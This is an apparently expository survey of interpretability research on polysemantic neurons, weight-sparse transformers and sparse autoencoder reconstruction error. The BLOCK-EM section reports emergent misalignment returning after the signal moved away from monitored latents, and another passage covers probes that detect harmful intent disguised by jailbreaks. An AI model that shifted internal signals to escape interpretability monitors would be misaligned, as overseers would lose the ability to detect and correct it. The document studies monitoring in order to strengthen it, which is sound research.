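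The example has four features, A, B, C and D. Exactly one is present at a time, each is equally common, and each is followed by its own token. The model has a single neuron, which is either on or off. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts the token perfectly when A is present, but otherwise three tokens are equally likely. If it is on for either A or B, two tokens are always equally likely. The last column of the table shows the result when the training loss is instead the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer.

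| The neuron is on for | Cross-entropy loss | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | ln 4 ≈ 1.39 | 0.75 |
| A | ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82 | 0.5 |
| A and B | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 | 0.5 |

Cross-entropy loss is lower for a neuron that responds to several features than for one that responds to a single feature, even when the neuron can only be on or off and superposition is therefore impossible. Squared error is the same for both. Bricken and colleagues note that this helps sparse autoencoders, which are trained with squared error, but that language models are not trained that way.

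This is because cross-entropy falls by the amount of information the neuron gives about the next token. A neuron that is either on or off gives at most one bit, when it is on half the time. Most features are much rarer than that. A neuron reserved for a feature that is present 1% of the time gives 0.08 bits, and one that responds to ten such features, never present together, gives 0.47 bits.

The argument has limits. If A were present half the time and the other three shared the remainder, the neuron would do best by responding to A alone, so a common enough feature can get a neuron to itself. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, had earlier made small artificial models more monosemantic with no increase in loss, just by changing which of several solutions training reached. Jermyn later co-wrote *Towards Monosemanticity*, which nevertheless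 concludes that architectural changes cannot make a language model fully monosemantic. The paper bases this conclusion on the example and the team's failed attempts, and does not prove it.

This kind of ambiguity loses information rather than hiding it. When the neuron is on for both A and B, nothing that relies on it can tell them apart, so the distinction is lost to the model as well as to its readers. The distinction could be hidden only if other neurons preserved it, as they might in a larger model. An unreadable neuron in a model designed to be readable is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the design has hidden anything.

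### Sparse weights and their price

Both SoLU and the one-neuron-at-a-time models restrict activations. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) instead restricted the weights, the connections between a model's parts. Barez and colleagues see the SoLU result as a motivation for broad constraints of this kind. The OpenAI team trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, keeping fewer weights as training went on. The sparsest models kept about 1 weight in 1,000. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few places, which makes it harder to spread a concept over many neurons.

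To test the result, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of parts, or circuit, that could do it with all other parts frozen at their average activity. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same overall loss.

The quotation mark circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones, and an attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) copies the second neuron's value to the place where the string has to end.

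Gao and colleagues tested for hidden features by freezing everything outside the visible circuit, which the SoLU study did not do. If the model had relied on features outside the circuit to do the task, its performance would have collapsed. Performance stayed good, and it became much worse when the researchers disabled the circuit and left the rest of the model alone. So for these tasks, the circuit contains what the model needs. But the tasks are few and simple, and Gao and colleagues found that in more complex circuits, concepts are often still spread across several parts that also do other jobs, though much less than in ordinary models.

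A part of a circuit can also carry more information than its label describes. In the circuit that closes nested lists, the strength of one channel's activation represents how deeply the current list is nested. A reader who notes only whether the channel is on would miss the depth. The researchers used this signal to predict a mistake. The model averages the signal over the preceding text, so a long enough list should dilute it until the model closes a nested list as if it were flat. The model did make this mistake, as did ordinary models of similar ability.

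Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested how much of a weight-sparse transformer can be understood without choosing a task in advance. They removed one weight at a time and recorded where in a body of text the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight matters, which they tested on new text. A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovered no more than 25%. The rule also had to apply to no more than half of all positions.

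| Model | Sampled nonzero weights that reliably passed |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's weight-sparse code model | 15% |
| Weight-sparse model trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model of the same design, same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a small ordinary language model | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helps, and the pair of models trained on the same stories is the fairest comparison. But even in the best case, 85% of the remaining weights have no short rule that works. Many of them barely affect the predictions, so their rules are hard to test. Among weights with a larger effect, about a quarter had a rule that passed.

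Neither study shows that sparse training made any particular feature harder to find. Both count how many parts a person can understand, as the SoLU ratings did, and that count can rise even if a few features become less readable. Gao and colleagues built a tool that could help test for this. They trained some sparse models together with an ordinary one, adding "bridges" that translate activations in both directions. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A second feature transferred less strongly. The bridges could also be used in the opposite direction, to see what happens in the sparse model to features that are easy to read in the ordinary one, but Gao and colleagues did not report such a test.

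Weight-sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of the same ability, for training and for use, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. At a fixed size, sparser models are less capable, though larger models give a better combination of sparsity and capability. The SoLU models matched ordinary ones with almost no extra compute. A readable design that needs no extra compute deserves more suspicion, because training may have produced a way around the constraint, although this can also happen in designs that need much more. The extra compute for weight-sparse models may also bring less benefit than it seems to, if the MLP neurons of ordinary models are already as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders, as *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports.

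### Penalising the features that people can read

The designs so far push a model towards readability in general. *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) instead penalises a model during training for using particular latents of a sparse autoencoder. The penalty is meant to prevent emergent misalignment while still letting the model learn a narrow task. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as incorrect financial advice, can start to behave badly on unrelated prompts.

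They worked with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 32 layers, and a finished autoencoder for layer 20. First they compared the original model with one that had become misaligned, and listed the latents whose activity differed most. They then tested these latents by intervention. Pushing the original model along a latent's direction had to produce bad behaviour, and pushing the misaligned model the opposite way had to reduce it. They kept 20 latents. For those that increase with misalignment, the penalty is

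Σₖ relu(zₖ − z⁰ₖ)²

where zₖ is the latent's activity in the model being trained and z⁰ₖ its activity in the original on the same text. The penalty is zero unless the latent becomes more active than it originally was. A mirror-image term covers latents that decrease with misalignment.

With one pass through the training data, a penalty of suitable strength reduced misaligned behaviour on unrelated prompts by 93%, averaged over six kinds of bad advice. Incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and the model learned the narrow task almost as well as it did without the penalty. Penalising randomly chosen latents did not produce this reduction in misalignment.

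With more passes through the same data, the misaligned behaviour gradually came back, even under strong penalties. Ustaomeroglu and Qu considered three explanations. The latents might have changed their meaning, the layers after the 20th might have learned to work around the penalty, or the signal might have moved to other directions at layer 20 or earlier.

To test the second explanation, they froze all the later layers, and the behaviour still returned. They then replaced the misaligned model's layer-20 activations with the original model's while it wrote its answers. The behaviour disappeared, so the signal was already present at layer 20. They searched this model for latents again and found new ones at the same layer that could influence the behaviour. Penalising these together with the original 20 latents kept misalignment lower during long training.

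The evidence against the first explanation is weaker. It is mainly earlier work on the stability of latents and the fact that the autoencoder still reconstructs layer 20 well. Good reconstruction is weak evidence about what individual latents mean.

Nothing in the training data rewarded the model for concealment, or even for the misaligned behaviour on unrelated prompts. The penalty blocked one way of producing that behaviour, but the model developed others as training continued. This is the clearest sign in these studies that pressure on readable features can move a signal out of them while the behaviour remains. However, the pressure was unusually direct, applied to 20 chosen latents, and a general preference for sparsity may not have the same effect.

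Whether the signal also became harder to read depends on how one looks for it. Someone who monitored only the original 20 latents would probably have underestimated the problem, but someone who repeated the whole search with the same autoencoder could still find latents that influenced the behaviour. At least part of the signal had therefore moved to other readable latents. Ustaomeroglu and Qu did not compare how well a linear probe detects the signal with and without the penalty.

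## How much does a sparse autoencoder leave out, and does it matter?

Ustaomeroglu and Qu could move a signal around inside a model because they were training it. Fitting an autoencoder to a finished model cannot move signals, so the important questions are how large the reconstruction error is and whether it contains anything that people or the model need. The answers depend a great deal on how one measures the error.

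### Three measurements that disagree

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the easiest measurement to compute, since it requires only the activations and their reconstructions. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance, so the FVU was at most 35%.

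Such figures are hard to compare, because a few tokens have activations many times longer than the rest and can dominate the average. Suppose that 99 tokens each lie at a squared distance of 1 from the average activation, and one token lies at a squared distance of 1,000. An autoencoder that reconstructs the extreme token perfectly but misses half the variance on the others has an FVU of 49.5/1,099, or 4.5%. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore calculates a separate "content" FVU for 44 public autoencoders. The autoencoders' developers had handled extreme tokens in different ways. Some left out the tokens that mark the start and end of a text, some rescaled every activation, and one filtered out long activations without specifying the threshold.

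A second measurement is how much worse the model predicts text when it runs on x̂ instead of x. Many researchers report this as "loss recovered", which compares the increase in loss from using the reconstruction with the increase from replacing the activation with zeros. The 16-million-latent autoencoder that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4 scores 98.2% on this measure, but with its reconstructions GPT-4 predicts text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute. Zeroing the residual stream destroys almost everything the model has computed, so even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison. If zeroing raised the loss by 10 units, for example, a score of 98.2% would still mean a rise of 0.18, which can be a large difference between language models.

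Prediction loss can also improve with little change in the variance explained. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on every layer of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba. Doubling the target number of active latents from 80 to 160 had little effect on the variance explained, but generally brought the model's predictions closer to the original ones. The extra latents presumably captured something that accounted for little variance but that later layers used, like feature B in the two-dimensional example.

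The third measurement is performance on a task, such as classifying texts from a few latents. Good reconstruction does not guarantee good task performance either. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) compared a standard autoencoder on Qwen3-8B with a variant whose encoder scores latents by cosine similarity, which ignores the length of the activation. Both recovered about 99% of the prediction loss, but on eight classification datasets, a probe on the single best latent scored 0.81 with the variant and 0.67 with the standard autoencoder.

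Two autoencoders that reconstruct equally well may have different latents. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on between 5 million and 500 million tokens. Those trained on the least data came close to those trained on the most in loss recovered. But for one design on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of the latents learned from 5 million tokens closely matched a latent in the 500-million-token version, compared with 29% of those learned from 50 million. A high reconstruction score is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has learned the model's own features.

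### Larger dictionaries help, down to a floor

If an autoencoder misses a third of the variance, the obvious remedy is a larger one. Gao and colleagues measured how far this goes. When they gave each autoencoder on GPT-4 the best size for its training budget, the error followed

FVU = 0.09 + 0.056·C^(−0.084)

where C is the compute spent on the autoencoder, as a fraction of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4. The second term is a power law, which shrinks by the same proportion each time C grows tenfold. With an exponent this small, the proportion is only 18%, and halving the term takes about 4,000 times as much compute. The first term does not shrink at all. If the formula held far beyond the experiments behind it, an autoencoder trained with as much compute as GPT-4 itself would still have an FVU of about 15%.

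Gao and colleagues consider this comparison "arguably unprincipled", because a wider autoencoder has more latents to choose from and so can reconstruct better without having found better latents. They also trained autoencoders until they stopped improving, while varying the number of latents n and the number active at once, k. With k = 128, their fitted formula works out at roughly

FVU = 2.14·n^(−0.22) + 0.18

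so that doubling the dictionary removes about 14% of whatever error lies above 0.18. The table gives the formula's values for three levels of sparsity. The figures for 16.8 million latents are extrapolations, since the fit rests on much smaller dictionaries.

| Latents active at once | FVU with 65,536 latents | FVU with 16.8 million latents | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 45% | 30% | 20% |
| 128 | 36% | 23% | 18% |
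| 512 | 30% | 19% | 16% |

A dictionary 256 times larger, with 32 latents active, does no better than the small one with 512 active. The floor falls only slowly as more latents are active.

Gao and colleagues had not expected a floor, but they added the constant because the fits were much better with it. They suggest that the activations may contain other kinds of structure, or noise that no dictionary can compress. The floor is not a mathematical limit, because an autoencoder with unlimited latents could have one for each point in activation space and reconstruct every activation from a single active latent. Such an autoencoder would be useless, since you couldn't learn from its latents how activations resemble one another.

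The law gives no reason to expect larger language models to be easier to decompose. With k held constant, autoencoders trained on larger models in the GPT-4 family needed more latents to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew.

Since then, the public collections have grown mainly by covering more models and layers. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) released JumpReLU autoencoders for every layer of two Gemma 2 models and some layers of a third. Its successor, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. For one of these models, Google's *Gemma Scope 2 4B IT* lists residual-stream dictionaries of 16,000 to 1 million latents, of which 10 to 150 are active. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers every layer of seven Qwen models with dictionaries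 of 32,000 to 128,000 latents, of which 50 or 100 are active. All of these dictionaries are far smaller than the one with 16 million latents trained on GPT-4 in 2024, so there is no reason to expect them to be more complete.

Part of the error comes from using one dictionary to cover all kinds of text. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trained autoencoders on text from a single domain and compared them with Gemma Scope on the same models. The specialised ones explained about 15–20% more of the variance at every level of sparsity tested. This suggests that a narrower autoencoder need not miss as much as a general-purpose one, though it does not remove the error floor.

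### Rare concepts are the first to go

Templeton and colleagues looked at which concepts a sparse autoencoder leaves out. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the team found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs in the 34-million-latent autoencoder.

To see what determined whether a concept had a latent, the researchers tested 100–200 examples each of chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They gave the model a short phrase about each example and recorded the five most active latents. Sonnet then wrote a description of each latent from its activity on other text, and a human rater judged whether any description was specifically about the concept. Concepts common in the training text almost always had a latent, while rare ones usually did not.

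In all three autoencoders, a concept had an even chance of getting a latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of living latents. A latent counts as dead if it never activates in 10 million tokens. In the largest autoencoder, 65% of the 34 million latents were dead, leaving about 12 million living ones. By this rule, an autoencoder would need about a billion living latents to have an even chance of representing a concept that comes up once in a billion tokens.

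The training loss explains the direction of this effect. By the variance formula from the earlier example, if one feature is a thousand times rarer than another but equally strong, a latent for it reduces the squared error by only about a thousandth as much. Templeton and colleagues speculate that the cut-off follows from Zipf's law, which states that the nth most common item is roughly 1/n as frequent as the most common one. A dictionary that learns the N most common concepts would then stop at a frequency proportional to 1/N.

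A reconstruction may still contain a concept that has no latent of its own. Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City, but their test would count the city as missing because neither latent is specifically about it. They also could not tell whether a concept's chance of getting a latent depends on how often it appears in the model's training text or in the autoencoder's, because the two were so similar. If it depends on the autoencoder's text, training on more text about a rare subject should help, and results with specialised autoencoders suggest that it does.

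How often a feature appears is a poor guide to its importance. A model may rarely encounter the idea of evading its monitors, but someone inspecting the model for safety might care more about that idea than about more common ones. An autoencoder trained on ordinary text is unlikely to learn a latent for it.

### Are the errors worse than random ones?

In March 2024 Wes Gurnee reported that the size of the error might be misleading in another way. He replaced activations in GPT-2 small with their reconstructions and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed, using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. He then did the same with random points exactly as far from the original activations as the reconstructions were. At every layer of the residual stream, the reconstructions changed the probabilities about 2 to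 4.5 times as much as the random points did. If an autoencoder's errors do more damage than random errors of the same size, then reducing their size may not make its reconstructions more faithful.

But an error in a random direction may do too little damage to be a fair comparison. Suppose a layer has 100 dimensions, real activations vary in only 20 of them, and later layers respond only to those 20. A random error has about a fifth of its squared length in those 20 dimensions. An autoencoder's error has nearly all of its squared length there, because it is the difference between a real activation and a close approximation of one. The part of the error that affects later layers is then about five times as large, in squared length, as for a random error of the same size, even if nothing is wrong with the autoencoder.

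*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) repeated the experiment with more realistic errors. One was the difference between two real activations taken from other text. Another was the difference between two random vectors that varied in the same directions as real activations, and by the same amounts. These errors avoided a problem with an earlier experiment by Heimersheim and a colleague, which had moved from the original activation towards another one. That partly subtracts the original, which is unusually disruptive in itself.

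Against these baselines, most of the gap disappeared. At layer 6 of GPT-2 small, the reconstructions changed the output about as much as the random vectors with realistic variation did. The two matched less closely at other layers, and Lee and Heimersheim did not explain why the match differed between layers. They also relied mainly on averages, which can hide a minority of very bad reconstructions.

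The reply shows that an autoencoder's errors are not unusually harmful for their size and location, but not that they are harmless. If features are directions, the difference between two real activations is a sum of feature directions, so an error that does as much damage as such a difference could also be made of features. But random vectors with realistic variation did about as much damage as real differences, so we can't tell from the amount of damage whether the error contains features. GPT-2's behaviour is also more complicated than a list of latents suggests. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) built artificial activations by adding latents together in realistic combinations. Around a real activation there is a plateau in which small changes barely affect the output, but the artificial ones had no such plateau.

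### Can anyone certify that a reconstruction is faithful?

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, tried to use the damage an autoencoder does to a model's predictions to calculate a guaranteed upper limit on the model's true prediction loss. If the reconstruction discards too much information, the limit is higher than the loss from giving every token the same probability, which makes it uninformative.

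They first ran an autoencoder on a set of calibration texts and recorded every latent that was ever among the most active. This is the pool. They then took new texts, ran the model on reconstructions that used only latents in the pool, and added up three quantities:

model's true loss ≤ loss with reconstructions + average change in loss + D × (share of texts that need a latent outside the pool)

D is the largest possible difference in loss between two predictions, about 17 bits for Llama-3-8B. It is finite because the model's predictions are mixed half and half with uniform guessing, which limits the loss from any single token. An added margin accounts for the limited number of test texts and shrinks as that number grows.

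The table shows the results for an autoencoder at four of the eight layers tested in Llama-3-8B. The model's own loss was 5.29 bits, and uniform guessing would give 16.97. The last column gives the limit the results would reach with unlimited test data.

| Layer | Loss with reconstructions | Same top prediction as the model | Best possible limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.72 bits | 0.8% | 26.29 bits |
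| 16 | 10.72 bits | 18% | 17.05 bits |
| 20 | 8.73 bits | 36% | 12.52 bits |
| 30 | 6.21 bits | 67% | 7.17 bits |

Layers 4, 8, 12 and 16 fail no matter how much data one collects, while layers 20, 24, 28 and 30 pass. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal found that this is partly because early errors have more layers in which to grow. But errors from the early layers also distorted the activations more than errors from the late layers did after just one layer. The choice of layer made little difference in GPT-2 small, so the pattern doesn't hold for every model. Some of the damage may also come from their procedure, which kept only the 64 most active latents regardless of how many the autoencoder had learned to use.

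This test is easier to pass than it sounds. The loss with reconstructions is roughly the model's own loss plus the average change in loss, and the formula adds that change again, so the limit is about the model's own loss plus twice the average change. At layer 30, for example, the limit is 5.29 + 2 × 0.915 plus a small allowance for missing latents, which gives 7.17. If no latents were missing, any reconstruction that raised the loss by less than about 5.8 bits would pass. Layer 20 passes although its reconstructions raise the loss by 3.4 bits and change the model's top prediction almost two-thirds of the time.

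Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal say that testing the model directly certifies its loss far more tightly. They certify it through the reconstruction to find out whether the reconstruction keeps enough information to support any conclusions about the model. Their certificate covers average loss, not the meaning of individual latents, and the average barely changes when a rare feature is missing. If a missing feature raises the loss by 10 bits on one token in 100,000, the average loss rises by 0.0001 bits.

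Their calibration experiments also give a rough sense of how many latents are rare. With 280,000 tokens of calibration text for Llama-3-8B, a quarter of the test texts needed at least one latent that had not yet appeared among the most active. That share fell to 0.3% with 2.24 million tokens.

### Do latents lack what a task needs?

A reconstruction can leave out a lot and still be useful if the latents capture the concepts people care about. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether a sentence was grammatical. They ran each text through Gemma 2 9B and took the activation of the last token at layer 20. They chose the latents, usually 16 or 128 of them, whose average activity differed most between the two answers, and trained a linear probe on them. They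 compared this probe with five standard methods applied directly to the activation, including a linear probe and a small neural network.

With enough methods, one will win on any given task by luck. To account for this, Kantamneni and colleagues chose the method that did best on validation data for each task, then compared test scores with and without autoencoder probes among the options. With plenty of balanced training data, they chose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including these probes lowered the average score slightly.

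The researchers had expected latents to help mainly under harder conditions. They tried training sets with as few as two examples, with very unequal numbers of positive and negative examples, and with up to half the labels wrong. In the tests with wrong labels, where validation data would be misleading, they compared a linear probe directly with a single autoencoder probe. Latents brought no meaningful average improvement in any of these conditions.

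They also tested eight tasks in which the test texts differed from the training texts. The autoencoder probes often did worse on these than a linear probe on the activation. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". The best latent had an AUC of 0.99 on English text. (AUC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) Its AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations because the latent was not active on the French phrase. Its label, "mentions of living rooms", does not indicate that it misses the phrase in French.

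An earlier Anthropic study found a small advantage for probes trained on autoencoder latents. It used a single dataset and took each latent's highest activity anywhere in the text, instead of its activity on the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues used the highest activity on 60 of their tasks, autoencoder probes beat the baselines 19.6% of the time, up from 2.2%. The figure fell to 8.7% when they also gave the baselines a better way of combining information across tokens.

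Dictionary size made little difference to the probes' performance, but having more latents active at once improved it, as one would expect if sparsity removes useful information from the code. Newer autoencoder designs may have done slightly better than older ones, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

Smith and colleagues reached a similar result in a study where a probe had to detect harmful intent even when a jailbreak (a trick to get around a model's refusals) disguised the request. They trained on about 4,000 prompts and tested on 3,850 others from different datasets, including jailbreaks not in the training data. The test also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to list synonyms for words in a dangerous question.

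A linear probe on the activation was almost perfect, with an AUC of 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe on the single best latent could not fit even the training data. Probes on about 20 latents did nearly perfectly on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Smith and colleagues had hoped these probes would generalize well, since with few inputs they should have had less opportunity to learn accidental patterns. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed about half the gap.

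Smith and colleagues offer several explanations and think a mixture is likely. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would have no single latent for it. The dictionary may lack some of the relevant directions, or its latents for accidental patterns may be just as good as the genuine ones. Absorption, in which a specific latent takes over cases from a general one, may also contribute. The team decided to give autoencoder research a lower priority, mainly because of these results and similar ones elsewhere.

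Latents were more useful for examining data. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best latents for separating their two classes responded to question marks. Only the harmless prompts contained questions, so they corrected the data. This correction probably helped the linear probe as well. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent for ungrammatical text that often conflicted with the labels of a well-known grammar dataset. When they had three language models judge 1,000 of its sentences, the majority vote differed from about a quarter of the labels. However, a plain linear probe could lead to the same discovery, and Kantamneni and colleagues could usually match such findings without an autoencoder.

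### What a weak probe on latents shows

In both studies, probes could recover the information from the activations, so the model still had it. A post hoc autoencoder does not change the activations, so a probe that performs worse on the latents suggests that information was lost in the latents, not hidden in the model.

Some of these results do not prove even that the code loses information, because most of the probes used only a small selection of latents. Smith and colleagues trained a probe on the whole reconstruction. Its AUC on unfamiliar prompts was about 0.95, which was 0.048 lower than that of the probe trained on the activation. After further training of the autoencoder on chat data, the difference was 0.039. On familiar test prompts, it was only about 0.002.

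The reconstruction is a weighted sum of the latents plus a fixed vector, so any linear probe on x̂ is also a linear probe on the full code:

w·x̂ = (w·W₂)z + w·b

A probe on the full code must therefore be able to reach an AUC of at least 0.95 on unfamiliar prompts. Most of the information about harmful intent was in the code, spread over more latents than a short list could cover. The remaining gap was still substantial, with the share of wrongly ordered pairs rising from about 0.1% to 5%. Some of that rise may reflect what the probe learned from its training prompts, so a probe trained on the unfamiliar kinds of prompt might close part of the gap using the same reconstruction.

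## What is in the reconstruction error?

Whatever the probes for harmful intent missed in the reconstruction had to be in the reconstruction error. But the error can also contain things unrelated to missing features, such as the autoencoder's mistakes about features it did find. Engels and colleagues, who called the whole error "dark matter", tried to separate these from the missing features.

### Splitting the error in two

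An autoencoder is a fixed function, so the activation completely determines the error. Engels and colleagues asked how much of the error a far simpler function could predict, namely multiplication by a single matrix:

M = the matrix with the lowest average ‖Mx − ε‖²

(The fit also includes a constant, which these formulas leave out.) The prediction, Mx, is the linear error. Whatever it misses is the nonlinear error, n, so the activation now has three parts:

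x = x̂ + Mx + n

In the earlier two-dimensional example, feature B had its own axis but no latent. The second coordinate of the error always equaled the second coordinate of the activation minus 0.05. A matrix and a constant can predict this error exactly from the activation, so B's displacement is entirely linear error.

A little algebra shows where nonlinear error comes from. Let K be the matrix that best predicts the reconstruction x̂ from the activation. The error is x − x̂, and least-squares fits add up in the same way, so Mx = x − Kx. Therefore

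n = ε − Mx = (x − x̂) − (x − Kx) = Kx − x̂

The nonlinear error is the difference between the reconstruction and its best linear prediction from the input. Sparse autoencoders have this error because they switch latents on and off. An autoencoder with no thresholds would have none, however many features it left out.

### How much of the error is predictable

Engels and colleagues tested 329 public autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each autoencoder, they fitted a matrix to predict the reconstruction error from the model's activations, using 150,000 activations to fit it and 97,000 others to test it. The matrices predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, often about half. The share was lower for autoencoders with larger dictionaries or more active latents.

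The size of the error was easier to predict than its direction. A single weighted sum of the activation's coordinates usually explained between 70% and 95% of the variance in ‖ε‖², though it did worse in the first and last few layers. Outside the first few layers, it was a much better predictor than the token's identity, the number of active latents or the activation's norm.

A weighted sum can predict a vector's squared length if the vector is a sum of perpendicular features that are each either fully present or absent. Suppose there are three such features, with strengths 5, 2 and 1. If the first and third are present, the squared length is 25 + 1 = 26. A probe with weights 5, 2 and 1 also gives 5 × 5 + 1 × 1 = 26, and the two agree for every other combination. We would therefore expect the size of the error to be predictable if the error consists of features that the autoencoder has not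 learned.

Shrinkage can explain at most part of why a matrix can predict the error from the activation. The reconstructions in Gemma Scope were about 10% shorter than the activations. If each reconstruction were just the activation scaled down by 10%, the error would be a tenth of the activation, and a matrix could predict it perfectly. The predicted error would then point in the same direction as the activation, with a cosine similarity of 1. The actual cosine similarity was about 0.5, so only about a quarter of the predicted error's squared length lay along the activation.

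In the middle layers, the nonlinear error hardly changed as dictionaries grew, as long as the number of active latents stayed the same. Suppose an autoencoder leaves 30% of the variance unexplained, half of it linear error and half nonlinear. If a larger dictionary reduces the total to 24% and the nonlinear part stays at 15%, the linear part falls from 15% to 9%. The same pattern held for individual tokens, and large autoencoders mostly did poorly on the same tokens as small ones. In other layers, the nonlinear error seemed to fall somewhat as dictionaries grew, but Engels and colleagues had few autoencoders to compare there. Allowing more latents to be active reduced the nonlinear error.

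### Three possible ingredients

To explain these results, Engels and colleagues proposed that the error has three sources:

ε = absent features + dense signal + introduced error

Absent features are those without a latent. Dense signal is any part of the activation that is not a sparse sum of directions. It could be noise, or features whose shape makes them hard to represent with a sparse code. Introduced error arises when the autoencoder represents a learned feature inaccurately, for example with a slightly wrong direction or strength.

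They suggest that the linear error consists mostly of absent features and dense signal, and the nonlinear error mostly of introduced error. Larger dictionaries would then reduce the linear error by learning more features, but the introduced error would stay about the same. When they extrapolated the trends to much larger dictionaries, the total error levelled off above the nonlinear error. They attribute the difference to dense signal, which would explain part of the error floor that Gao and colleagues found.

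No one knows the true features of a language model, so the researchers tested their account on artificial activations. They took reconstructions from a Gemma Scope autoencoder, which are sparse sums of known directions, and passed them through the same autoencoder again as if they were activations. They switched off some latents to imitate absent features, added noise to the input to imitate dense signal, and added noise to the output to imitate introduced error. The estimate of dense signal had a correlation of 0.98 with the input noise, and the estimate of introduced error had a correlation of 0.90 with the output noise. Neither estimate had a correlation above 0.14 with the other kind of noise.

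A second check failed. This time the activations were sums of about 100 directions, drawn from 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions. To imitate an autoencoder, the researchers left some directions out of each sum. They added no mistakes or noise, so on their account there should have been no nonlinear error. But the nonlinear error grew as they left out more directions, peaked in the middle of the range, and then shrank.

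Engels and colleagues attribute this to random vectors being a poor substitute for real activations, and other experiments support that explanation. But the formula n = Kx − x̂ also predicts the result. The reconstruction equals the activation when nothing is left out and is zero when everything is, and a matrix can reproduce both cases. In between, the matrix would have to keep some directions and delete others, which it cannot do exactly when 100,000 directions overlap in 4,000 dimensions.

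### Missing features can end up in either part

Superposition is thought to produce this kind of overlap in real models, so the nonlinear error could include features that the autoencoder never learned. The earlier toy examples show how much this can matter.

| What the autoencoder does | What the error contains | Share of the error that is linear |
|---|---|---|
| Has no latent for a feature on its own axis | The missing feature | 100% |
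| Has latents for two of three arrows 120 degrees apart | The missing third feature | About 67% |
| Has a threshold that silences feature B when it appears without A on their shared axis | The missing cases of B | About 3% |
| Makes every latent 10% too weak | No missing feature | 100% |

In the second row, each feature is present 1% of the time and never together with another. The autoencoder perfectly reconstructs the two features it has learned and outputs zero when the third is present, yet a third of its error is nonlinear. In the fourth row, by contrast, the autoencoder itself introduces all of the error, and all of it is linear.

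In the second and third rows, the model itself stores the missing feature in a form that a linear probe cannot fully read. Engels and colleagues acknowledge the general point in an appendix, where they treat the nonlinear error as an upper limit on the introduced error. The gap between the actual introduced error and that limit depends on how much a model's features overlap.

### Tests on real errors

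They also compared the two parts in real models, beginning with the size test. The size of the linear error was easier to predict from the activation than the size of the nonlinear error, which fits the idea that the nonlinear part contains fewer unlearned features.

Next they chose an autoencoder on Gemma 2 9B because its linear and nonlinear errors were about equally large, and trained a new sparse autoencoder on each error. The one trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, and the one trained on linear error left 54%. They measured interpretability by having a language model describe each latent and use the description to predict where the latent would be active. Latents from the linear error scored about 5 percentage points higher.

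These differences are in the expected direction, but they are small for two things that are supposed to have different origins. The nonlinear error also yields fairly interpretable latents, but this doesn't show that it contains missing features. Since n = Kx − x̂, it is built partly from the reconstruction, so a second autoencoder could find traces of latents that the first already has.

To test whether the model is sensitive to each part of the error, the researchers added one part at a time to the reconstruction and ran Gemma 2 9B on the result. Each part recovered lost prediction accuracy roughly in proportion to its size, with perhaps a slight advantage for the linear error. Leaving out the nonlinear error therefore harms prediction. But the reconstruction plus the nonlinear error equals Kx, the original activation multiplied by one fixed matrix. The model may do better on Kx because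 Kx restores missing features, or because it lacks the distortions an autoencoder introduces by switching latents on and off.

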